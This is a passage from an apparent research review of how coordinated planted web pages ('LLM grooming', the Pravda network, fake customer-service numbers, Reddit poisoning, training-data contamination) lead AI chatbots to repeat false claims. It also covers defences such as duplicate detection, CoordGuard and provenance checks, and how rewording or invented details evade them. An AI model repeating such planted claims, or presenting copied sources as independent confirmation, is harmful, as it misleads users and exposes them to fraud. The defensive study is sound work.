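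The results suggest that one page may be enough for someone promoting Calder Valves, if it is on a site the service already cites and nobody else has written about the certificate. Even many pages on an obscure site may achieve nothing. The promoter would need pages on three separate sites only if the service required three sources, and these studies give no sign that the live services did.

To find out whether apparent independence matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the number of pages fixed. They could write six articles on each of many invented topics. For a random half of the topics, all six would go on one site under one name. For the other half, they would go on six sites with different owners, each under a different name. The service would have to cite all the sites about equally often, and the wording would have to vary equally in both sets of articles.

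Even then, using six sites would increase the chance that a search found at least one of the articles. The researchers would therefore need to compare answers for which the service had retrieved the same number of planted pages. Services usually don't show which pages a search returned, but Guerra and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT's web interface did.

The researchers would also need to record whether the service stated the claim as fact, as well as whether it linked to a page. Running the test with and without an honest page that denies the claim would show whether agreement among the planted pages matters more when another page contradicts them. If articles spread across six sites were more convincing than the same number on one site, the service would be treating separate sites as separate evidence. Otherwise, spreading the articles would only improve their chance of being found.

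## Have real campaigns used it?

Propagandists, fraudsters and pranksters have all planted coordinated false records on the web, and AI systems have repeated some of them. Nobody has shown that a system accepted a claim because the records looked independent, so a successful campaign may only confirm the field tests' finding that one well-placed page can be enough in a data void.

The table lists four separate claims about three campaigns. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin news websites. Dark Sourcery is security researchers' name for a fraud that plants fake customer-service numbers. The third campaign comes from a Reddit group whose members invent stories to mislead AI systems. "Reported" marks a finding that rests on one research team or one press article.

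| Claim | Pravda network | Dark Sourcery | Reddit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody planted false records | Established | Reported | Established |
| The records were coordinated | Established | Reported, though the number of groups involved is unclear | Reported |
| An AI system repeated them | Established, but researchers dispute how often | Reported for some questions | Reported for one story, since corrected |
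| Apparent independence was the reason | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### One story on 150 websites

VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering information operations, reported on the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. The network has grown a great deal since. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

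The network had about 150 sites by then. About 40 of them are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so a casual reader could take them for local news outlets. The network does no reporting and republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials through what Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* calls "a broad set of seemingly independent websites". If fifty of the sites carry a claim an influencer made up, many of the copies will be translations, which software that compares wording would miss.

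Honest newspapers also share text, so technical evidence is a better sign of coordination. *The Pravda Network*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes how the lab and the Finnish company Check First examined the websites' setup and traced the operation to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and its owner.

### Evidence that AI systems were the target

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network's articles were probably entering the training data of language models. It called this "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of material to influence what language models later output. According to Moody's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the group thought the intended audience was automated because the network is enormous, it duplicates its own material, and people find its sites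 hard to use.

These reasons are suggestive, but a cheap automated operation might look much the same whatever its purpose. Its operators might also publish large numbers of pages to rise in ordinary search results, or to impress whoever pays for them. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote a statement of intent from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but it is not evidence of what the operators of these sites intended.

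Other people have spread the Pravda network's material further. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to one another's posts. A search program could then find a claim both on a Pravda site and in a Wikipedia article that relies on it. The journal article that cited bixonimania likewise added a second source that relied on the first.

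### A third of answers or one in twenty

Two audits in spring 2025 got very different results when they measured how often chatbots repeated the network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that four chatbots supported false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%.

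| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 |
| Claims tested | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on well-known false claims and 5 on obscure ones |
| Wording | Included a question that assumed the false claim | Neutral yes-or-no questions |
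| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Other answers | 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive | 95% did not support it |

The detailed NewsGuard percentages come from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

The most visible difference is in how the questions were worded. One of NewsGuard's, quoted in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*, was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" The question assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list its sources with links. That wording encourages the chatbot to check the claim. NewsGuard's wording is realistic, because people do ask loaded questions, but it measures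 both how well a chatbot resists a false premise and how far the network has reached it.

In Guerra and colleagues' field test, sceptical questions mainly prompted more warnings. A loaded question may have the opposite effect, making the chatbot less likely to dispute a page it would have found anyway.

The choice of questions also matters, but including easy ones cannot account for most of the gap between the study's rate and NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues asked each question 32 times, using four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 answers in all. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and were presumably easy because reputable outlets had covered them thoroughly. If all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the rate for those ten would be only 6.6%. If all 21 came from NewsGuard's five questions,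 the rate for those five would be 13%, still well under half of NewsGuard's figure.

Scoring is harder to assess. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, and that it lumped together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, which seems to meet the second objection, but without the rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it separated the categories. Alyukov and colleagues used only two categories and counted answers that left the matter open as not supporting the claim, so their 95% includes answers that NewsGuard would have called inconclusive.

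Timing may have helped the chatbots in the later audit. By 22 April, NewsGuard's findings had been in the news for more than six weeks, and search programs could find articles debunking its example stories. Press coverage of the hot-dog hoax had the same effect. The audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and Gemini's rate of 13.5% in the second audit, against 5% overall, shows how much that can matter. The published results do not show how much of the gap comes from wording, timing, scoring, or the choice of chatbots and stories.

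Both percentages also look more precise than they are. In the second audit, three of the four chatbots' answers to a repeated question differed only 3 to 4% of the time. Asking 32 times mostly showed that the answers were stable, so the 5% is effectively based on 13 questions. NewsGuard's figure of one third is based on 15 stories.

### Whose pages the chatbots were using

A chatbot that repeats a claim spread by the Pravda network may have got it elsewhere, because the network's sites copy from state media and influencers whose own pages are also on the web. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Citations don't fully show where an answer came from, and the chatbots may have learned some of the claims in training. But these results don't tie most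 of the false answers to the network, and NewsGuard's 33% counts repetitions of a claim regardless of the chatbot's source.

Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, and Grok-2 produced the other six. Of these, 20 were among the 160 answers about obscure claims, which appeared only in Pravda stories, and 14 were among the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited a Pravda site. Most of the 34 answers disputed or at least questioned the claim, but about ten presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which is a partial success for a propagandist because it treats a fabricated story as a position in a debate.

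Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, not because Russian actors have groomed the models. They reason that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of questions. This is a good argument against the idea that the network has changed what models say about Ukraine in general. It is a weaker argument against manipulation, because a campaign that plants pages for search programs to find would produce the same pattern, with its pages appearing only where honest pages were absent or ranked lower.

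The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target particular voids. They doubt that this one does, since the sites translate whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. The pages are still planted and coordinated, but if the researchers are right, the network fills voids only by accident.

The well-known claims are the most informative about independence. Russian propaganda often repeats stories about NATO troops and American biological weapons, so the network had probably published many agreeing pages on them, but none appeared in the answers. Agreement among many sites did not visibly outweigh honest coverage, most likely because the search programs ranked the honest pages higher and the models never read the copies. Neither audit compared a story on one Pravda site with the same story on many.

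### From web pages to training data

The network's pages could also reach a model through its training text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Despite this steep rise, the articles make up less than 0.002% of the archive, since each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items. Their share could be far larger on a narrow topic, and DFRLab expects them to skew future models' output about Russian foreign policy. DFRLab could not test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network wrote most of its articles.

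The researchers tested older propaganda instead. They gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could produce the rest, which would suggest that the text was in its training data. It reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not complete articles from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta filters and deduplicates its training text, so pages in the archive may never have reached the model.

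A third campaign, by the Chinese-linked network Glassbridge, failed because many of its pages load their text only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's program does not run scripts, so it archived those pages without their text.

Even the RT result is only weak evidence of belief, because a model that can recite an article may still reject its claim when asked about it. The article also came from one openly named outlet, so any effect the 17 copies had came through repetition. DFRLab cites the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents as grounds for concern, but a false fact is harder to plant than a meaningless trigger.

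### Later audits and sanctioned outlets

NewsGuard's later figures do not settle the dispute. In January 2026 the company tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims about topics in the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This was a general audit, not a repeat of the Pravda test, so the fall from 33% to 28% is no evidence that the network had lost influence.

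In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots citing Russian propaganda from an outlet sanctioned by the European Union. In September, The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) described a Reporters Without Borders investigation, which found that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media. The EU blocked two such outlets, RT and Sputnik, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

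A chatbot that links to RT by name raises a legal and editorial problem, but the reader can see the source. It would be false corroboration if the chatbot cited both RT and a Pravda site that had copied the same story, and presented them as separate sources. These reports do not establish that this happened.

### Fake telephone numbers for real companies

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a fraud campaign that they named Dark Sourcery. It targets people who want to call a company, for example to change a flight or reach a bank. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), the operators plant fake contact details on many web pages, including posts, reviews and imitation support pages, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview sometimes present them as genuine. The person who answers the call offers to help,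 then asks for card details or charges far more than the company would.

The researchers' detection system found attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi. That figure counts brands for which fake phone numbers were planted, whether or not a chatbot ever repeated them, and the press accounts give no success rate. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports thousands of new posts a day and attributes them to automated campaigns by hacker groups. Each campaign is coordinated almost by definition, since a fake number helps a fraudster only if it leads to their own call centre, but the groups may be unconnected.

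Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible, as a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Because of this variation, a test needs to repeat the query many times and measure how often the false number appears. The variation does little to protect customers, because the fraud is profitable even if only an occasional caller gets the false number.

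Lasker told Globes that people are wary of links in emails but fully trust a telephone number when an AI system presents it as fact "and corroborated by multiple sources". This comes close to describing false corroboration, but he was talking about the effect on the customer, which leaves open whether several sources had any effect on the AI system.

The security company Aurascape documented an earlier campaign of the same kind in December 2025. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that when Aurascape's researchers asked Google's AI Overview for the American reservations number of the airline Emirates, it gave fake numbers and cited ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university websites. Fraudsters had hacked or manipulated all ten. A customer who saw the ten links could reasonably have taken them as confirmation that the numbers were real.

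This case looks the most like successful false corroboration. The planted pages also had a correct answer to compete with, because Emirates has real telephone numbers. But the ten links do not show that the system needed ten pages, or even two. The airline's own page may have ranked low for that question, leaving the planted pages with little competition. *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, a company press release carried by AM 920 The Answer, describes the attackers' goal as becoming "the single source", which suggests that Aurascape's researchers thought position mattered more than agreement. Removing nine of the ten pages and asking again would have tested whether the number of pages mattered.

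### A president and his rabies

In June 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to "poisoning" AI systems posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies. For some time afterwards, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether he was dead got an AI summary that gave 7 June as the date of his death. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the source for this episode, calls it a synchronised attack and says the error appears to have been corrected. The group formed in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

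The posts would not have fooled a human reader. According to one post, Trump had caught the disease from a bite by Vice President JD Vance, who had died at age 205. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the content clearly satirical.

News reports about a living president rarely state that he is alive. They imply it by describing what he did that day, so a search for pages about his death could easily miss them. This may explain how such a story could succeed about one of the most heavily covered people in the world. If there was a data void, it was in coverage of whether he had died, rather than in coverage of him generally.

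In the terms used for Calder Valves, this is collusion, because separate people settled on one false story. A program might have counted several accounts telling it as several witnesses. But AdNews does not report how many posts the summary drew on, and a single post could have produced the same sentence. The members also made little effort to seem independent, since they posted publicly in a group whose name described what they were doing.

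## Can the text of records show that they were coordinated?

A program that finds three records about Calder Valves can compare their texts. In the databases discussed earlier, copying could be detected from many shared errors, but a search usually returns only a few pages about one claim. Researchers have tried to find common origins in such pages by matching sequences of words, checking whether a later report adds names or figures, and measuring how similar the texts are in meaning. Each method catches some planted records, but honest reports of the same event also resemble one another, so a program that discards similar records also loses some true information.

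### Matching sequences of words

Search engines need to recognise near-copies because, by some estimates, as many as 40% of web pages duplicate another page. The standard method, which Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* explains, divides each text into shingles, overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. "Calder Valves has held a safety certificate for eight years" contains six five-word shingles, starting with "Calder Valves has held a" and "Valves has held a safety". The software then calculates the overlap between two texts, known as the Jaccard coefficient:

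J = number of shingles in both texts / number of shingles in either text

Changing one word in the middle of a 400-word article affects only five of its 396 shingles, so J stays at about 0.98. But changing "a" to "its" in the ten-word sentence above leaves one shared shingle out of eleven, and J drops to 0.09. A text with a change every few words shares almost no shingles with the original.

A collection of 200,000 articles contains about 20 billion pairs, too many to compare in full, so a technique called MinHash reduces each text to a short list of numbers. The software assigns a random number to every shingle and records the lowest one in each text. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two recorded numbers match only if both texts contain that shingle. The probability of a match is therefore exactly J, the share of the combined shingles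 that appear in both texts. Repeating this with 200 random numberings and counting the matches gives a good estimate of J, and the software can skip pairs whose lists have no matches.

Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, using five-word shingles, 64 numberings and a threshold of 0.6. The share changed little under other settings. It was 19.9% with a threshold of 0.5 and 17.4% with 0.7, and comparing whole articles instead of their first 2,000 characters raised it only to 19.4%. The software joined the linked articles into 12,243 chains. Most covered two outlets, but 165 covered between 11 and 50.

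All the false matches in the labelled sample came from boilerplate, so they were fairly easy to prevent. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but the matching then missed seven genuine pairs it had previously found.

Rewording was a much bigger problem. The software linked 92% of edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions reworded by three language models. The researchers made the edited reprints by removing the credit, the first line and the last 30% of each article, and told the models to keep every fact, name and number. The typical overlap was 0.81 for the edited reprints and about 0.05 for the rewrites. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this, because a threshold low enough to flag 5% of a comparison set of other outlets' reports would still have caught only 6% of the rewrites by phi4,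 one of the three models.

### Looking for new names and details

A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures of the original, whereas a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to find another witness or another number. Metales and colleagues built a test on this difference. Their software extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from an earlier report o and a later report r, and calculates the novelty of the later one:

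N(r | o) = number of items in r that are not in o / number of items in r

This method treats the later report as a copy if its novelty, N, is below 0.4, where N is the share of its items that are missing from the earlier report. Suppose the directory entry on Calder Valves gives the company's name, its town, the certifying body and the eight years. A news item that repeats all four and adds only a product name has a novelty of 1/5, or 0.2, and counts as a copy. A reporter who visits the factory might repeat the four items but add a certificate number, an inspection date, a manager's name and a quotation. That report has a novelty of 4/8, or 0.5, and counts as separate.

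To test this on real news, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of articles without seeing the software's scores or each other's labels. They agreed that the two articles reported the same event independently in 100 pairs and came from the same source, such as an agency story or interview, in 63.

| Later report | Typical novelty | Share treated as copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
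| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test separates machine rewrites from independent reports well. If you pick one of each at random, the rewrite has the lower novelty about 98% of the time. An older measure of shared vocabulary did equally well on this comparison, so the test's success does not depend on names in particular.

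The method mostly fails on natural derivatives, the articles that journalists write from an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add new names and figures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these articles but also flag 5% of independent reports. Matching word sequences distinguishes the articles better, since journalists often keep long passages of the original, but neither method would be enough alone.

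Natural derivatives are a normal part of news production. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how agency staff, local bureaus and newspapers could each edit or shorten an American wire story. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with reports the agency had received from 15 foreign agencies. It found that 387 articles (37%) had a closely matching sentence in a foreign report that had arrived earlier. Its headline figure of 52% probably includes matches with reports that arrived too late to be the source. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other. The rest involved several sentences on at least one side, as happens when a journalist merges or condenses reports.

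An attacker can also add invented details, which lowered the detection rate for phi4's rewrites from 91% to 74%. The novelty score doesn't depend on what a report claims. A report that a minister confirmed a story and one that the minister denied it may contain the same names.

### Giving a judge one report from each chain

Metales and colleagues used both tests to group reports into chains, then showed a judge model only the earliest report from each chain. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. In the copying and rewriting attacks, each false claim appeared in an original article and at least ten copies or rewrites of it. In the collusion attack, each one appeared in two articles that had not copied each other. The table gives the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

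| Judge and evidence | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details | Colluding lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |

With all reports shown, both judges accepted copied and reworded lies more often than true claims, which usually came with fewer reports. Removing the copies reversed this, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 rejected about 30% of the true claims it had previously accepted, probably because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

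The result for copied lies somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers took the copies from chains that the same software had already found. The result for rewrites does not have this problem. An earlier simulation used word matching alone and four judges. Showing the judges one report per chain reduced their acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 points and of true claims by at most 4.2 points. Acceptance of copied lies fell least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 75% to 65%, because it tends to believe a single report.

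One missed copy is enough to make a lie look as if it had two sources. If the software catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and sending more copies raises that chance. But when phi4 reworded 20 articles ten times each, the software missed 6% of the rewrites, all from three articles. Independent misses would have been spread across about nine.

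The researchers also tried accepting every claim that appeared in two chains, without using the judge. This rule accepted half of the true claims and 99% of the coordinated lies.

### CoordGuard and the distance between meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, which lets software calculate how similar two texts are even if they use different words. Li and colleagues, whose experiment on voting defences planted three passages per question, used embeddings to build a filter called CoordGuard. They reasoned that planted passages must be close to the question for the search program to select them, and close to one another because they support the same answer. CoordGuard therefore looks for a tight group of passages near the question, whereas many older filters look for passages that differ from the rest.

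It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the similarity sᵢ between each passage and the question, and the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each pair of passages.
2. Multiply Sᵢⱼ by the smaller of sᵢ and sⱼ, so that a pair gets a high value only if both passages are close to the question.
3. Link the pairs whose values are unusually high compared with the other pairs for that question.
4. Score each linked group of two or more passages and select the one with the highest score.

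The score of a group C with |C| passages is

Φ(C) = (average Sᵢⱼ in C) × (average sᵢ in C) × log(1 + |C|)

A group scores highly if it has many passages that resemble both one another and the question. Using natural logarithms, if the average similarity is 0.9 between passages and 0.85 to the question, a group of two passages scores 0.84 and a group of three scores 1.06. The score can be calculated without knowing the right answer or having examples of past attacks.

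CoordGuard can remove the selected group every time or only when its score is unusually high. To set the threshold for the second option, the operator runs the filter on questions without planted passages and picks, for example, the score that 80% of them do not exceed. The table compares these versions using two embedding models, e5 and Contriever. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when there is no attack.

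| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success when a planted passage got through |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always filter, e5 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Always filter, Contriever | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Threshold at 80%, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Threshold at 90%, Contriever | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Threshold at 95%, Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |

Always filtering with e5 stopped the most attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 13.6 points. The model could answer 15.5% of the questions without any documents, so the filter removed most of the benefit of searching. The loss varies with the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, and attack success fell from 73.5% to 30.9%.

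The filter found a group to remove for about 90% of clean questions, almost as often as for attacked ones, and on average it deleted about half of the five passages. However, on the questions where it found a group, attacks succeeded less often when the filter chose which passages to delete (13.8%) than when the researchers deleted the same number at random (46.9%).

The versions with a threshold kept more accuracy and stopped fewer attacks, because the scores of clean and attacked questions overlap. A randomly chosen attacked question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 66 to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding model.

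CoordGuard was weakest when only one passage was planted, which left no coordination to detect. In the test that varied only the number of planted passages, attack success with the filter was 21.3% for one, 6.7% for two and 8.1% for three. Against the version that always filters, choosing passages for their low scores raised attack success only from 18.0% to 21.9%. Attack success was higher, at 29.0%, when the passages were written to be less alike. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimised against the whole system.

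CoordGuard still found a linked group for about 94% of questions in each of two further tests. In one, three planted passages gave incompatible reasons for the same wrong answer. In the other, each of the three supported a different wrong answer. CoordGuard therefore seems to detect mainly that passages are closely related to the question, whether or not they agree on the answer.

*CleanBase* (2026) describes a filter that scans a collection before anyone asks a question. It links each document to those closest in meaning, drops the weaker links and flags groups whose documents are all linked to one another. When documents were planted in a collection of 2.68 million honest ones, those planted for the same question were consistently similar to one another, while the similarity between honest documents varied much more.

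### Honest reports also resemble one another

Genuine passages about one person or event can also form a tight group near the question. In 80% of the clean cases where CoordGuard lowered accuracy, the group it detected contained the only passages that supported the right answer. Removing duplicates first would have helped little, because near-copies accounted for only 1% of these cases.

Lee and Kim measured the same trade-off with their groups of six reworded passages. An embedding filter with a similarity threshold of 0.90 caught 98.6% of the planted groups but also flagged 12.1% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. At 0.95, it caught 85.8% and flagged 1.8%. At 0.99, it flagged only 0.2% of honest pairs but caught 2.0% of the groups. Even at 0.95, a search that returns ten honest passages on one topic would produce about 0.8 false matches on average, because ten passages form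 45 pairs.

Social media posts present the same difficulty over a longer period. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted invented campaigns into real data from 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. In each campaign, 5 to 20 channels spread a fictional story among ordinary posts. The researchers therefore knew which channels were coordinated, which is rarely known for real campaigns.

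Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked perfectly or almost perfectly on the behaviour they were designed to detect. They did no better than chance once the channels reworded their posts, left out links or spread their posts over six hours. An embedding detector found every campaign in which each channel posted the story four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel posted a vague claim only once a day, the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

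In the hardest case, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. Among the real channels, it flagged 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official outlets were the most likely to be flagged. Some of the flagged channels may be coordinated, since nobody has established that they are not. But an operator who discarded all the flagged channels would exclude some political groups much more than others.

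### When wording and origin point in opposite directions

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes an experiment that varied wording and origin separately. It used the same kind of company memos as the tests described earlier, with four revenue estimates for each of 200 companies. The four estimates either all came from one memo or each came from a different memo with its own evidence. Software then replaced each estimate's explanation with standard text, in either similar or different vocabulary, without changing the estimate. A filter grouped the reports by the embeddings of these explanations. Ideally, each group would correspond to one memo.

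| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Four reports from one memo | Wording correctly suggests one origin | Wording wrongly suggests several origins |
| Four reports from four memos | Wording wrongly suggests one origin | Wording correctly suggests several origins |

Changing the wording shifted the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while increasing the number of memos from one to four shifted it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

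Adjusting the filter's threshold could not fix this. At a setting meant to balance the four cases, the filter merged 62% of pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. Every other threshold left at least one of these error rates at 84.6% or higher. The errors also affected the final estimates. With four reports from one memo, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often when the wording differed.

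The test was deliberately extreme. The software chose the standard text without reading the reports, so the explanations contained no clue to their origin. Real reports often contain clues, such as a distinctive phrase or an unusual error. The experiment also used only one small model and one grouping method. It illustrates the paper's theorem about rules that receive only the reports, but it does not measure how often wording misleads a filter in practice.

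### Collusion without copying

Methods that look for copies have not solved the problem of collusion, because colluding reports are not copies of each other. In the test with real news articles, showing phi4 one report per chain reduced its acceptance of colluding lies only from 62% to 61%. The software merged 5 of 513 colluding pairs, about the rate at which it wrongly merged independent reports of true claims. This is unsurprising, because Metales and colleagues placed the colluding lies in pairs of articles they had already judged independent.

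Merging reports more freely catches some collusion but also leads to fewer true claims being accepted. When the researchers' simulated software merged 30% of independent reports instead of 5%, phi4 accepted fewer colluding lies (48%, down from 58%) but also fewer true claims (42%, down from 49%).

CoordGuard does not require one text to derive from another, so it might remove the accounts of three friends who had agreed to lie about the Calder Valves certificate, but also those of three customers who had each called the certifying body. Both sets could give the same company, certificate and date in three different styles, and comparing the texts would not show which set was honest.

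## What does knowing where records came from add?

Three lying friends differ from three honest customers in where their information came from. A program with this information can count the original sources of evidence instead of the records. The theorem about rules that receive only the reports explains why the program needs information from outside the reports to do this.

The program would trace each Calder Valves record back, group the records that share a root and count the groups:

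| Record | Where the trail leads | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directory entry | A form that the applicant filled in | Applicant |
| News item | Text sent from the applicant's email address | Applicant |
| Customer review | An account registered with the same address | Applicant |

The three records form one group, so the claim fails a rule that requires three groups. An honest supplier might fail it too. If its certificate is in the certifying body's register and everything else written about it comes from its own brochure, its records form only two groups.

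Tracing records is the hard part, because the trails in the table come from logs that websites seldom publish, and a careful attacker would use three email addresses. Some systems therefore infer where records came from, while others use only sources that publish that information.

### Rewarding search agents for a second root

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, had judge models infer the evidence roots of documents. The judge reads a question, the documents a search returned and the final answer, then works through up to six checks. The first three test whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited documents support it, and whether those documents trace to at least two evidence roots. The rest cover how the answer summarises its sources and handles conflicts between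 them. An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all.

The researchers examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a correctness test. The most common failure, found in 85 answers (33.2%), was citing several pages that did not have two separate origins. Counting the cited websites would not have revealed this, because nearly every answer cites more than one. The cause was probably ordinary copying, and the answers were still correct, but an assistant that treats copied pages this way could do the same with planted copies.

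Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters as the judge. It gave the correct score in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38.3% before training. They used its scores as a reward while training another model to write answers from fixed sets of documents. On 512 questions, the average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed the two-root check rose from 31% to 62%.

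Much of this gain came from answers that had previously lacked a usable citation. Among answers that reached the two-root check, the pass rate rose only from 57% to 65%. The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. The judge identifies roots from the documents' text, using clues such as identical figures or a credit to a news agency, so three invented accounts of separate factory visits might well pass.

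Training of this kind can also reward a model for presenting copies as confirmation. If all the documents on a question share one root, no honest answer can pass the two-root check, so Zhao and colleagues treat high scores on such questions as a sign of either this behaviour or an error by the judge.

### Models that see the links but don't use them

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models use provenance information they already have. They gave twelve models sets of five web pages about invented subjects. In 100 sets, all five pages ultimately relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. In 96 matched sets, at least two independent primary records supported the claim. Seven models presented the weakly sourced claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five did so in at most 5% of cases, and still accepted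 79 to 100% of the well-supported claims.

Some of that caution came from the weak source's wording. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished one origin from two. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which had seemed careful before, accepted most claims with a single origin. This version of the test is closer to an attack, since an attacker has no reason to plant a page that presents its claim as a guess.

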